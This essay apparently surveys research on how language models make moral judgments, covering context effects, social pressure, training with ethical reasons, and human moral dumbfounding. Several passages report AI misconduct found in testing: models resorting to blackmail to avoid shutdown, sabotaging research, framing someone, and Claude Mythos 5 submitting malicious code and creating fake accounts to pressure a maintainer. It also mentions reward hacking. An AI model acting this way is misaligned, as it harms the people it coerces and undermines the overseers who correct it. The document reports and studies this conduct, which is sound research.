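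Each model answered each version 60 times, with three phrasings of the question, two orders for the options and ten repetitions of each combination. Averaging over these answers reduces the influence of wording and order. The contextual preference shift is then

shift = P(breaks the rule in the altered dilemma) − P(breaks the rule in the original)

Suppose a model chooses to kill the leader in 18 of its 60 answers about strangers and in 24 of its 60 answers about family. The probability of that choice rises from 0.3 to 0.4, a shift of 10 percentage points.

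In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule. All three alterations made nearly all the models more willing to break it, typically by 5 to 15 points. Spelling out the consequences had the largest average effect. GPT-5.1 changed less than most models, by 5.3 points for consequences, 3.7 for emotion and 4.7 for relationships. Letting it reason before answering changed these figures by less than 1.5 points. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were less sensitive to context than their predecessors, while newer open models from Meta and DeepSeek were more sensitive.

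Some of this may be sensitivity to things that matter morally. Preventing further crimes is a reason to act, unless the original dilemma already implied it. Many people think they owe more to their family than to strangers, and Ross's list of duties leaves room for that. It is less clear that the screams matter morally. Anyone who thinks about kidnapped hostages knows that they are terrified, so the recording may only make that fact harder to ignore.

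Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not include morally irrelevant changes as a control, so it is hard to know how much a model's judgments would have shifted if the extra sentence had been about the weather. They also designed all the alterations to favour breaking the rule. A model that followed whatever answer a prompt favoured would produce positive shifts without weighing the moral considerations. Adding some details that favour keeping the rule, such as a good chance that the police will free the hostages, would help to rule this out.

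The results don't favour holism over contributory standards either. Making the beneficiary a relative raised rule-breaking by 15.7 points on average when the rule was against depriving people of pleasure, but by only 3.9 points when it was against disabling them. The weight of the relationship varied with the case but its direction stayed almost constant, as Guarini's weaker kind of contributory standard predicts. However, the researchers chose alterations that they expected to push one way, so the direction had little chance to change.

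### Agreeing about the case but not about the context

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people, mostly young Europeans, about 20 of the dilemmas. Each person saw only one version of a dilemma. On average, 57 per cent chose to break the rule in the original versions. The relational version raised this by 12.2 points, the emotional version by 10.5 and the consequentialist version by 8.3. Most models showed the opposite pattern and responded most to consequences. Sauter and Schirmer had told people to go with their gut feeling, which they think may explain some of the difference.

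They then compared each model with the survey. For the original dilemmas, they sorted the answers into three groups (break the rule, keep it, or too close to call) and counted how often the model's answer and the people's fell into the same group. For the changes of context, they calculated a correlation to test whether the dilemmas in which people shifted most were also the ones in which the model shifted most. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

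| Model | Agreement on the originals | Correlation for consequences | Correlation for emotion | Correlation for relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

GPT-4o mini agreed with people most often about the original dilemmas. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, agreed with them only about a third of the time, but it came closer to matching how their judgments shifted with consequences and emotion.

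This can happen because one measure compares verdicts and the other compares changes in verdicts. Suppose that people and a model are both evenly split about smuggling medicine for a stranger and about killing a gang leader to free strangers. If the patient and the hostages were relatives instead, people might become much more willing to smuggle and no more willing to kill, while the model does the reverse. Nobody could have predicted this from the original verdicts, because they didn't show which features of the cases they depended on. A benchmark that only compares verdicts doesn't show this either.

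The survey is too small to show how large the mismatch is, though. With 20 dilemmas, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only six of the study's 66 correlations do. The human figures are also noisy. If the 132 people were spread evenly over the four versions, about 33 judged each one, and the difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 12 points, which is as large as the average shift. Even a model that shared people's sensitivities exactly would therefore get only a modest correlation with data like these.

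### Looking for context inside a model

Sauter and Schirmer also examined the hidden activity of one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 106 dilemmas, they recorded the activity at the end of the original and altered prompts and subtracted the original from the altered. A weighted average of these differences gave a direction in the model's state space. Pushing the model's activity in that direction as it judged new dilemmas increased the effect of the altered context, while pushing it the other way shrank the effect and eventually reversed it. The model's scores on general tests fell by only 1 to 3 points.

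A single direction for emotional context worked across dilemmas on different subjects. This suggests that the model treats such context partly in a general way, which may be a problem for particularism. But the direction was an average that gave most weight to dilemmas in which the change in context had made the model more willing to break the rule, and no weight to those in which it had made the model less willing. The direction may therefore represent a willingness to break rules rather than the context that prompted it.

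*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examines a similar ambiguity in 14 models. The components that seem to handle morality may respond to moral content, to normative judgment or only to cue words. One pair of prompts contrasts lying to save innocent lives with lying to save your public face. Both end with "is morally", and the model has to continue. Other prompts end with the same two words but concern etiquette, prudence or taste. A component that also responds to these may be tracking the word "morally". According to the paper, choosing components because they did well on certain pairs inflates any estimate from those same pairs.

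### Finding what matters

The kidnapping dilemma states what is at stake and offers two options, which is more guidance than ordinary life gives. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) argues that most moral tests "pre-highlight" the relevant features, so that a person has already picked them out for the model, as with Guarini's classifier. The tests leave out irrelevant details such as the weather, use loaded verbs such as "steal" and "save", and end with a dilemma. Readers also assume that a short story mentions things for a reason.

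Kilov and colleagues gave 12 short cases from existing datasets to six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3), all now well behind the best available. For each case, a model had to identify the relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else it would want to know. Members of the public answered the same questions. Another 590 people read pairs of answers without being told which came from a model and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

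The researchers converted these choices into scores, with the human answers fixed at 0. If a model's score is β, the formula

P(the model's answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

gives its chance of beating the human answer. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, so it would win about 58 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1 and DeepSeek V3 also beat the human answers on this task, and no model did significantly worse than people on any of the five.

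The second experiment used 12 new cases without morally loaded language, in which irrelevant details surrounded the relevant ones. The researchers also recruited professional moral philosophers. This time, three models were significantly worse than the public at identifying relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped from 0.14 to −0.35, meaning it would win about 41 per cent of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored −0.21 and DeepSeek V3 −0.14. The other three did not differ significantly from people. None of the models differed significantly from people in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a conclusion.

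Kilov and colleagues describe this as a striking reversal, and it fits the particularist view that noticing is a separate skill. But only some models showed the reversal, and there are other possible explanations. The researchers chose the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer. Different people also wrote the human answers in the two experiments. If the second group wrote better answers, every model's score would have dropped even if the new cases were no harder for the models.

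The philosophers did no better than the public on any task. Perhaps moral philosophy doesn't improve this skill, or perhaps readers without philosophical training don't prefer the kind of answer that philosophers write. The study measured moral skill only by its readers' preferences, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

### The same conflict, told differently

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested the other kind of sensitivity. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum, r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and strangers decide who was at fault. Four models judged each post and 11 rewritten versions of it. They could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict.

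Some versions contained trivial edits, such as a change in the weather. Others retold the post in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's usual language. A third group added a line meant to sway the verdict, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". On a smaller set of posts, the researchers left the text alone and changed how they asked for the verdict. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed. Its first row shows how often a model's verdicts differed when it was given an identical prompt three times.

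| What changed | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (three identical runs) | 3.9 | 6.2 | 13.4 | 9.8 |
| Trivial details | 7.3 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 7.6 |
| Lines meant to persuade | 12.1 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| Point of view | 17.2 | 22.8 | 27.0 | 30.2 |
| Explanation before verdict | 21.0 | 13.0 | 27.0 | 30.0 |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 39.0 | 11.0 | 19.0 | 21.0 |

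van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits cause little more than the models' ordinary inconsistency. This is less clear for GPT-4.1, which changed its verdict after 7.3 per cent of trivial edits but was inconsistent on only 3.9 per cent of unedited posts. Even so, the models passed this test fairly well. Moving the story into the third person had a much larger effect. So did moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, the part of the input where developers usually put general instructions. Where the instructions go can't make anyone more or less to blame.

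Point of view is a less clear case. Someone describing their own quarrel has a reason to make themselves look good, so a careful reader might trust a first-person account less. The rewriting may also have removed signs of remorse or self-pity. However, two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts and found that all kept the central conflict.

In one post, a small change in wording changed the models' verdicts. A man's girlfriend often suffers severe anxiety after having caffeine. When she asked him to make her some Earl Grey tea, he gently tried to discourage her, and she felt judged. Three of the four models returned a verdict that no one was at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question, which asked whether he was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Three models now assigned him the blame, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's response described him as paternalistic.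 His confidence might be evidence about his character, but the edit did not change how he had treated his girlfriend.

Some of the added lines contain information that could reasonably matter, such as an admission that the narrator had reacted this way before, so the models' sensitivity to such information can be roughly compared with their sensitivity to point of view. Lines meant to persuade changed 10.8 per cent of verdicts on average, while changes in point of view changed 24.3 per cent. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a line that supports the narrator has little room to change a verdict that already favours them. But it would be worrying if a model's verdicts depended more on who tells a story than on what that person has done before.

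The models were least stable when blame was unclear. Verdicts that no one was at fault changed 54.0 per cent of the time, compared with 8.9 per cent for verdicts against the other party. People also waver over hard cases, and it would be fine for a model to express that uncertainty openly, but these models gave firm verdicts that depended on how someone had told the story.

Removing the list of verdicts to choose from had the largest effect. The models then tended to offer sympathy and practical advice, and about 55 per cent of verdicts differed from the originals. That figure is probably too high, because another model had to infer a verdict from each piece of advice, and two people who tried the same task agreed only 66 per cent of the time. Still, the share of answers that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a quarrel may therefore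 get a much kinder answer than the verdict it would give in a test.

Models that reason at length before answering were not much steadier. The researchers tested o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and a version of Claude with extended thinking, and 19.4 per cent of the models' verdicts changed overall.

### Pressure without a reason

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested how nine models, including GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, respond when told in the prompt, without reasons, that experts or most people favour a particular answer. They used 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two possible answers, one of which an existing benchmark labels correct.

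Kim and Flanigan measured how often helpful pressure, towards the correct answer, led a model to correct a wrong answer, and how often misleading pressure, away from the correct answer, led it to abandon a correct one. The first rate divided by the second is the model's compliance asymmetry, A, which is above 1 if the model follows helpful pressure more readily than misleading pressure.

On factual questions, helpful pressure worked 40.2 per cent of the time and misleading pressure 31.8 per cent, and A averaged 1.58 across the models. On moral questions, the rates were 36.8 and 37.1 per cent, and A averaged 1.04. The models followed moral pressure about equally often whether it was right or wrong, which Kim and Flanigan call directional blindness. More capable models were better at telling good advice from bad on factual questions, but not on moral ones.

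A problem with this interpretation is that the models answered only 50.3 per cent of the moral questions correctly before any pressure, which is what guessing would achieve. Suppose that a model gets 100 questions right and 100 wrong, and that pressure can change 20 of the answers in each group. Misleading pressure then makes 20 correct answers wrong, helpful pressure corrects 20 wrong ones, and A is exactly 1. This happens because the benchmark's labels are unrelated to how easily pressure changes the model's answers, not because the model is insensitive to the difference between good and bad moral advice.

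The models answered 69.1 per cent of the factual questions correctly. They could have learned some answers and guessed others, so they had something to check the advice against. Kim and Flanigan repeated part of the analysis with answers that the models gave confidently and with questions on which most models agreed. Misleading pressure still worked more often on moral questions than on factual ones, but these checks don't show that the models' moral answers matched the labels any better than chance.

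GPT-4o's starting score was strangely low. It answered only 48.6 per cent of the moral questions correctly, even though they came from ETHICS, a benchmark that Talat and colleagues describe as a set of "clear cut" scenarios. Perhaps converting the questions to a choice between two answers made some of them unclear. Until someone explains the score, directional blindness remains only a possibility.

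The experiment shows that pressure alone can change moral answers. GPT-4o gave up 13.1 per cent of its correct answers under misleading pressure, and GPT-4o mini gave up 68.2 per cent. Asking the models to reason briefly first raised the average share given up from 37.1 to 50.7 per cent. Telling them to judge independently of other people's opinions reduced it to 16.3 per cent, but the models then ignored helpful pressure about as often as misleading pressure.

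A better test would compare how much social pressure and reasons each change a model's judgment. Researchers could tell the model that most people think Jill did wrong and, separately, that a shove would have stopped Jack. If the model judges well, the second statement should change its judgment much more than the first.

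## What learning from labelled cases leaves out

People's moral judgments change with the way someone tells a story, but most people get better at judging as they grow up. In the 2000s, a few researchers asked whether a machine could improve in a similar way and whether neural networks were a good place to start.

Colin Allen, Wendell Wallach and Iva Smit divided approaches to machine morality into top-down ones, which give a machine an ethical theory to apply, and bottom-up ones, which let good conduct develop through learning or simulated evolution. In *Artificial Morality*, they wrote that a principal goal of the field was to design machines that act as if they were moral agents, and that different strategies needed different criteria for success.

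*Merging Top-Down and Bottom-Up*, a chapter in Wallach and Allen's 2009 book *Moral Machines*, treats virtues as a hybrid of the two approaches. Honesty can be described explicitly, but people seem to acquire it as a character trait from the bottom up. The chapter therefore considers whether neural networks would be suitable for teaching robots right from wrong.

Wallach (2007) pointed out that researchers had hardly applied machine learning to moral development. Psychologists such as Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg described the stages children go through as they learn to make moral decisions. Engineers might borrow from those theories, but only if they had a machine that could develop in stages. Guarini's first network, published in 2006, learned from 22 cases of killing and letting die.

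Churchland had more faith in networks but made similar admissions in 1998. He called artificial learning a "poor and pale reflection" of what happens in brains. He also thought that learners often have to master the simplest skills first, and that skewed examples produce skewed categories. A child who grows up without decent examples may learn perfectly well, but the child's moral categories will work only in that environment and be hard to unlearn.

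### Who chooses the features and the verdicts

Guarini chose which features the network could receive and decided the right verdict in each case. Language models take ordinary prose as input, which largely removes the restriction on features. But Kilov and colleagues found that some of these models were worse than the public at separating relevant details from irrelevant ones.

Models also no longer depend entirely on verdicts chosen for their training. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, including text in which people blame, thank and forgive each other. *No, alignment isn't solved*, a March 2026 article in Transformer, reports that leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever understand human values. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a safety researcher quoted in the article, thinks pretraining now gives models a fairly good understanding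 of those values.

Text can also be a skewed set of examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic think this explains some bad behaviour by Claude, the company's family of models. They used fictional scenarios in which a model acts as an agent with a goal and tools such as email, and can achieve its goal by doing something seriously wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers suggest that the model was falling back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, probably from science fiction.

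They then trained a model on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of new stories in which AIs behave well. It misbehaved significantly less often, even though the stories weren't specifically about situations like those in the tests. This supports Churchland's point about skewed examples. The effect of the name is weaker evidence, because earlier safety training may have taught the model how "Claude" behaves.

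Developers still choose the standard that models are trained to meet. Anthropic has written a constitution that explains how Claude should act and why, and uses it to produce training data. In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which Claude, working on its own, trained other models to reduce failures such as deception and flattery. But Claude aimed to improve the models' scores on public benchmarks, so people had already decided what counted as a failure.

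Parents also choose the standards they teach their children, so that choice alone doesn't distinguish machine learning from moral development. A bigger difference is that children can grow up to reject some of what they learned.

### Revising earlier verdicts

Guarini's contrast cases could expose an inconsistency between two of the first network's verdicts, but someone still had to decide which verdict to change. Churchland thought brains could do more, because connections that feed activity back into the network might lead a person to see several separate kinds of case as examples of one category they had previously used for something else. Thomas Hobbes did this when he presented all our obligations as parts of a social contract. Churchland also thought societies slowly revise the moral categories they teach as people find out what it is like to live by them.

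Language models can now do a limited kind of revision. For one training set, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude draft advice for a user with an ethical problem. Claude then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the advice to fit that part better. Training on the rewritten advice changed a model's weights, so the revision affected how the model behaved in later cases. Without the rewriting step, the trained model misbehaved in 19 per cent of tests instead of about 1 per cent.

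However, this procedure revises only the advice. On Rawls's view of ethics, a firm judgment about a case could also be a reason to change the constitution. Anthropic's researchers discouraged models from acting on such a judgment alone. When generating training data, they instructed the model to argue loudly against any rule it found unjust, but to leave the final decision to humans.

That seems sensible while nobody can check a model's moral judgment very well. But it means the model practises objecting to a rule without ever having to work out a better one and follow it.

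### Recognizing wrong and acting well

Churchland describes two patients whose brain damage affected different parts of their moral lives. An infection left the first, known as Boswell, unable to form new long-term memories, so he could remember no more than the last forty seconds. It also damaged the lower half of both his temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain. Although his eyesight was fine, when researchers showed him pictures of emotionally charged and potentially violent scenes, he saw nothing sinister in them and made up innocent explanations.

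The second patient, EVR, was a respected accountant, a devoted father and a faithful husband. When he was in his mid-forties, surgeons removed a tumour from the front of his brain. His IQ remained 140, but within six months he had lost his job for irresponsibility. He repeatedly made bad financial decisions, his wife divorced him, and a second marriage soon ended. The operation had damaged the connections between an area involved in complex planning and the amygdala, which is involved in fear and anxiety. The neurologists Antonio and Hanna Damasio think that gut feelings normally warn people away from bad options, and that EVR's no longer influenced his decisions.

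Churchland's examples of failed moral perception (Boswell) and failed moral behaviour (EVR) are not quite as clear as he suggests. Boswell couldn't read negative emotions in people's faces, so he may have lacked evidence that something was wrong rather than the ability to judge it. EVR's behaviour was often more imprudent than immoral, and Churchland doesn't report any tests of his moral judgment. But Saver and Damasio reported in 1991 that a patient with the same kind of damage had kept his social knowledge, which supports the view that people can know how to behave and still behave badly.

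Guarini's networks classified acts but never performed any, so the only problem they could have had was Boswell's. Wallach wrote that computers' lack of bodily emotions was perhaps the most discussed moral difference between them and people, though it might also protect them from being carried away by emotion. In a later chapter, *Moral machines*, Wallach and Vallor argue that utility functions and preferences, which AI researchers often use to represent values, have no ethical significance of their own. They think engineers should aim for something more like embodied virtue.

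Now that models can act, some have done things they apparently recognized as wrong. In one scenario from Kutasov and colleagues, an AI has instructions to serve American interests. It learns from emails that a man called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. One model wrote that using the affair as leverage could be considered blackmail, but that its main goal came first.

In a more serious incident, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, mentions this among the incidents that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, has helped to investigate. The actions alone don't show whether the model recognized them as wrong. Lindsey writes that such investigations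 often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which features of the context drove its decisions.

The model that turned to blackmail resembles EVR, but the cause may be different. EVR had lost something that used to hold him back. In the blackmail scenario, the instructions gave the model a competing goal. In the model's response, the wrongness of blackmail counted as a reason against it, but the goal outweighed that reason. If this reasoning produced its behaviour, the model had a motive to avoid blackmail, but the motive was too weak.

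Training can strengthen such a motive without built-in fear or sympathy. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, the best training reduced misbehaviour from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. Nobody has shown that the model came to feel anything, so bodily emotion may be just one way of connecting moral knowledge to action.

A model can still describe Claude's views differently from its own. After training models on documents about the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues asked some questions in two ways, "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The answers differed, even for the more recent Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, many schoolchildren could explain their school's position on bullying without sharing it.

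### Acting and living with the results

Aristotle thought people become just by doing just things, and a network that only sorts cases can't learn that way. The philosopher Stenseke notes that several researchers have recommended virtue ethics for artificial moral agents because it emphasizes character and development. One proposal, *Artificial Moral Cognition*, combines neural networks with evolutionary computation, which repeatedly selects and varies the most successful candidates. It presents the resulting agent as an illustration of particularism and applies the agent to an example based on Garrett Hardin's lifeboat metaphor, in which people in a crowded lifeboat must decide whether to let others in.

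Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This lets a model learn from its own actions. But at the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's reinforcement learning against harmful behaviour took place in ordinary chats without tools, where refusing or granting a harmful request had no effect on anyone.

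A score also contains much less information than the consequences of a real act. Someone who breaks a promise may find out that a friend had turned down a job in reliance on it, and so learn something about what promises are for. A low score shows only that the grader disliked something about the response. Kutasov and colleagues add that their methods wouldn't prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing what the grader was supposed to reward.

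Once a model is in use, its weights normally don't change in response to the consequences of its actions. Developers do most of the learning from experience. They study what went wrong and change the training of the next model, as Anthropic did after Claude 4 resorted to blackmail.

### Transfer to new kinds of case

A learner who has only seen thefts of money might not recognize the theft of an idea. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examines how far moral training carries over to new cases, using two collections of everyday situations. Annotators had labelled each situation with a judgment, a rule of thumb and a moral foundation, which is a broad concern such as fairness or authority. In one example, someone reminds a coworker who crashed into their car to pay for the repairs. The judgment is "You should," the rule is that you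 should pay if you crash into someone's car, and the foundation is fairness.

The researchers first trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to identify the moral foundation. It did much better on the cases it had trained on than on new ones. Increasing the number of training cases from 1,000 to 210,000 brought almost no improvement on new moral cases, while accuracy on a comparison task, deciding whether a text was positive or negative, rose towards 100 per cent.

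Liu and colleagues blame the way language models represent meaning. Models learn that words are similar if they appear in similar contexts, but cases that involve the same moral concern may share very few words. They give the example of "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed", which are both labelled as undermining authority. Guarini's network had the same problem with rape and enslavement.

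Inconsistent labels are another possible explanation. Many people would call the act at the birthday party unkind before they called it a challenge to authority. If the labels are inconsistent, no amount of training will produce accurate predictions. Liu and colleagues argue that the task wasn't too difficult, because the model learned some of the training sets almost perfectly, but a model can also memorize inconsistent labels.

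They also examined two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, after training them to produce judgments. For a new situation, they gave each of a sample of training cases a score:

score = cosine similarity × P(training label | training case)

The cosine similarity compares the model's hidden activity patterns for the two situations. It is 1 if the patterns point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The probability measures how well the model learned the training case. Suppose the new situation is asking a neighbour to pay for a broken window. If the training case about a car crash has a similarity of 0.9 and the model gives that case's label a probability of 0.8, the case scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One about a birthday party, with a similarity of 0.3 and a probability of 0.9, scores 0.27.

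For each new situation, Liu and colleagues then compared the average probability the model gave to the labels from the higher-scoring half of the sample with the average it gave to those from the lower-scoring half. The average was higher for the higher-scoring half in at least 97 per cent of the new situations. They conclude that the models generalize by relying on similar training cases.

This result is less informative than it looks. A model calculates its answer from its hidden activity, so situations with similar activity will tend to get similar answers whatever the model has learned. In Jill's network, the two impermissible killings produce the same hidden activity, so they can't get different verdicts. An excellent judge of moral cases might also pass this test. The score doesn't measure the important thing, which is whether the model groups cases by the features that make acts right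 or wrong.

The study also tested whether it helps to give a model more than a situation and a verdict. Some models learned to produce the moral foundation or the rule of thumb before the judgment. The table shows how closely the wording of Mistral's judgments on new cases matched that of the annotators' judgments, with 1 being a perfect match.

| What the model produced before the judgment | Social Chemistry | Moral Integrity Corpus |
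|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.230 | 0.071 |
| Moral foundation | 0.464 | 0.314 |
| Rule of thumb | 0.464 | 0.061 |

Naming the moral foundation helped with both collections, but a rule of thumb helped with only one. Mistral had to write the rule for each new case itself, and a badly chosen rule could lead to a worse judgment, which may be why the rules helped less than a generalist might have expected. The measure is also crude, since "You should" and "It's right" mean much the same but have no words in common. All three models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the study can't show how well the best current models transfer what they learn.

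### Adding reasons to the cases

Kutasov and colleagues worked with larger models and tested conduct instead of wording. In their three main tests, they tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations very like the tests, but misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. For the next sets, they generated the responses with added instructions, such as to be deeply opposed to deception, and removed these instructions before training. The AI in these examples also behaved well, but it was more likely to discuss its ethical obligations. The best of these sets reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent.

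They also tried examples in which the user, not the AI, has the dilemma. The user could achieve something reasonable by breaking a norm or getting around some form of oversight, and the AI gives thoughtful advice. These examples were much less like the tests, but a far smaller set of them worked just as well.

| Training examples | Amount (millions of tokens) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
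| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good conduct | 30 | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good conduct with ethical reasoning | about 30 | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

The bigger difference was in a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour, where the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

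The drop from 15 to 3 per cent is good evidence that a model learns more from examples with reasons than from examples of conduct alone, since the AI resisted temptation in both sets. But its conduct wasn't identical in the two sets. In one response with the added instructions, the AI planned to document the problem, state its objections and go through the proper channels. A model could learn from this what to do instead of cheating, as well as why cheating is wrong.

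The results of training on advice are harder to interpret. Without the final rewriting, this training was hardly better than no extra training, so asking for advice wasn't enough, and most of the improvement came from the quality of the answers. Rewriting an answer to fit the constitution could improve its reasons, its recommendations or both, and the experiment doesn't show which.

Training on documents uses no examples of the tested conduct. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on text about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, many of which described a character's thoughts and feelings as it made a decision. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The researchers don't know which parts of the stories helped, and think any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked.

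Another experiment shows more directly why cases might not be enough. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could still end up with different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed.

The same problem arose with the enjoyable hanging, where the same verdicts fitted three theories about the value of pleasure. An explanation can support one theory over the others. Generalists can take this as evidence that stated principles are useful in moral learning. Particularists can accept that without agreeing that the trained model applies the principles as premises, since the documents might instead change which features of a case it responds to. But if learners go wrong without explanations, particularists will find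 Hooker's challenge about moral education harder to answer.

Explanations haven't solved the problem of transfer. Alignment training is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, but in December 2026, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, Lindsey wrote that it "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

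The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed on Anthropic's own tests that some kinds of training transfer better than others, and warned that their models might still misbehave in situations the tests didn't cover. Anthropic used the new methods on every model it released from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, so Claude Mythos 5 had presumably learned from explanations as well as examples before it attacked the software project.

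## Experiments on whether people can state the reasons for their moral judgments

In Anthropic's experiments, models learned more from good conduct with ethical reasoning than from good conduct alone. Parents also usually give reasons when they tell a child off, so one might expect adults to know the reasons for their moral judgments. Since 2000, psychologists have tested this by asking people to explain their judgments, arguing against the explanations and, in one study, secretly reversing the judgments.

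Suppose a juror votes to convict Jill but can't give a convincing reason. The reason may be absent, if nothing the juror would accept as counting against Jill led to the vote. It may be inaccessible, if the vote depended on the fact that a shove would have stopped Jack but the juror can't tell that this fact mattered. Or the juror may invent a reason, sincerely citing something that had no effect on the vote. Psychologists call this confabulation, and people can do it whether the real reason is absent or only inaccessible.

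### A verdict that outlasts its reasons

Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) described the best-known experiment on this question in *Moral dumbfounding*, a report from Lund University's psychology department that never appeared in a journal. They interviewed 30 students at the University of Virginia about the Heinz dilemma, in which a man steals a drug to save his wife, and two other stories involving cannibalism and incest. The experimenter also asked the students to drink juice that had been in contact with a sterilized cockroach, and to sign away their souls. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the researchers expected students to reason calmly about Heinz but to react strongly to the rest without being able to explain why.

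In the incest story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college, have sex once while travelling. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. When students called this wrong, the experimenter challenged their reasons. If they mentioned inbreeding or emotional damage, the experimenter pointed out that the story ruled out both pregnancy and emotional harm. At first, 20 per cent of the students said what the siblings did was OK, and by the end 32 per cent did. Many of the others said something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong."

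The researchers called this moral dumbfounding, which means stubbornly holding on to a moral judgment, with some puzzlement, without reasons to support it. In an interview with Sommers (2005), Jonathan Haidt said that some students seemed flustered while others were "comfortably dumbfounded". Haidt concluded that knowing that something is wrong and explaining why are separate processes.

The students' verdicts outlasted the reasons they gave aloud. If they sincerely gave up those reasons, their verdicts didn't depend on them, and the reasons may have been invented. But the students may have had other reasons, and it isn't clear that they gave up the ones they stated.

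### Reasons that people stopped mentioning

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students didn't believe the story. They asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. These undergraduates mostly believed that the siblings would keep their secret, with an average rating of 83. But the average was only 25 for the claim that the siblings' relationship would not suffer, and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

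The researchers then repeated the argument with 28 other students, 21 of whom disapproved. These students could choose from five reasons about harm and add their own. Some of the listed reasons were about harm that the act *could* have caused. The happy ending doesn't rule out those reasons, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has still done something wrong.

After the experimenter insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur, no one changed their verdict, but the average number of listed reasons fell from 2.0 to 0.3. Fifteen of the 21 students appeared dumbfounded, choosing an option that said they had no strong reason but felt the act was wrong. Yet all 21 later said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences.

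When the researchers pointed out this inconsistency to 17 of the students, all of them admitted they should not have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured, or thought the rules required them to assume the act was harmless. So the students knew their reasons but thought they weren't allowed to use them.

Royzman and colleagues also looked for people who had no reason for their moral judgment. In their study, 53 students judged the siblings and, four weeks later, said whether they believed the act was harmless and whether it is wrong to break a moral norm when nobody gets hurt. Only 14 believed the act was harmless and thought harmless violations acceptable, and four of those 14 had called the act wrong. In interviews, one of the four changed the verdict and another gave up the principle about harm. A third said they had used "not OK" only to describe what society thinks.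 Only one of the 53 students (1.9 per cent) still disapproved and couldn't explain why.

About 36 of the 53 students disapproved, including 4 of the 14 who had no supporting reason (29 per cent) and about 32 of the other 39 (82 per cent). If moral judgments had nothing to do with reasons, this gap should be smaller. Doubts about the siblings' relationship also predicted disapproval better than disgust did.

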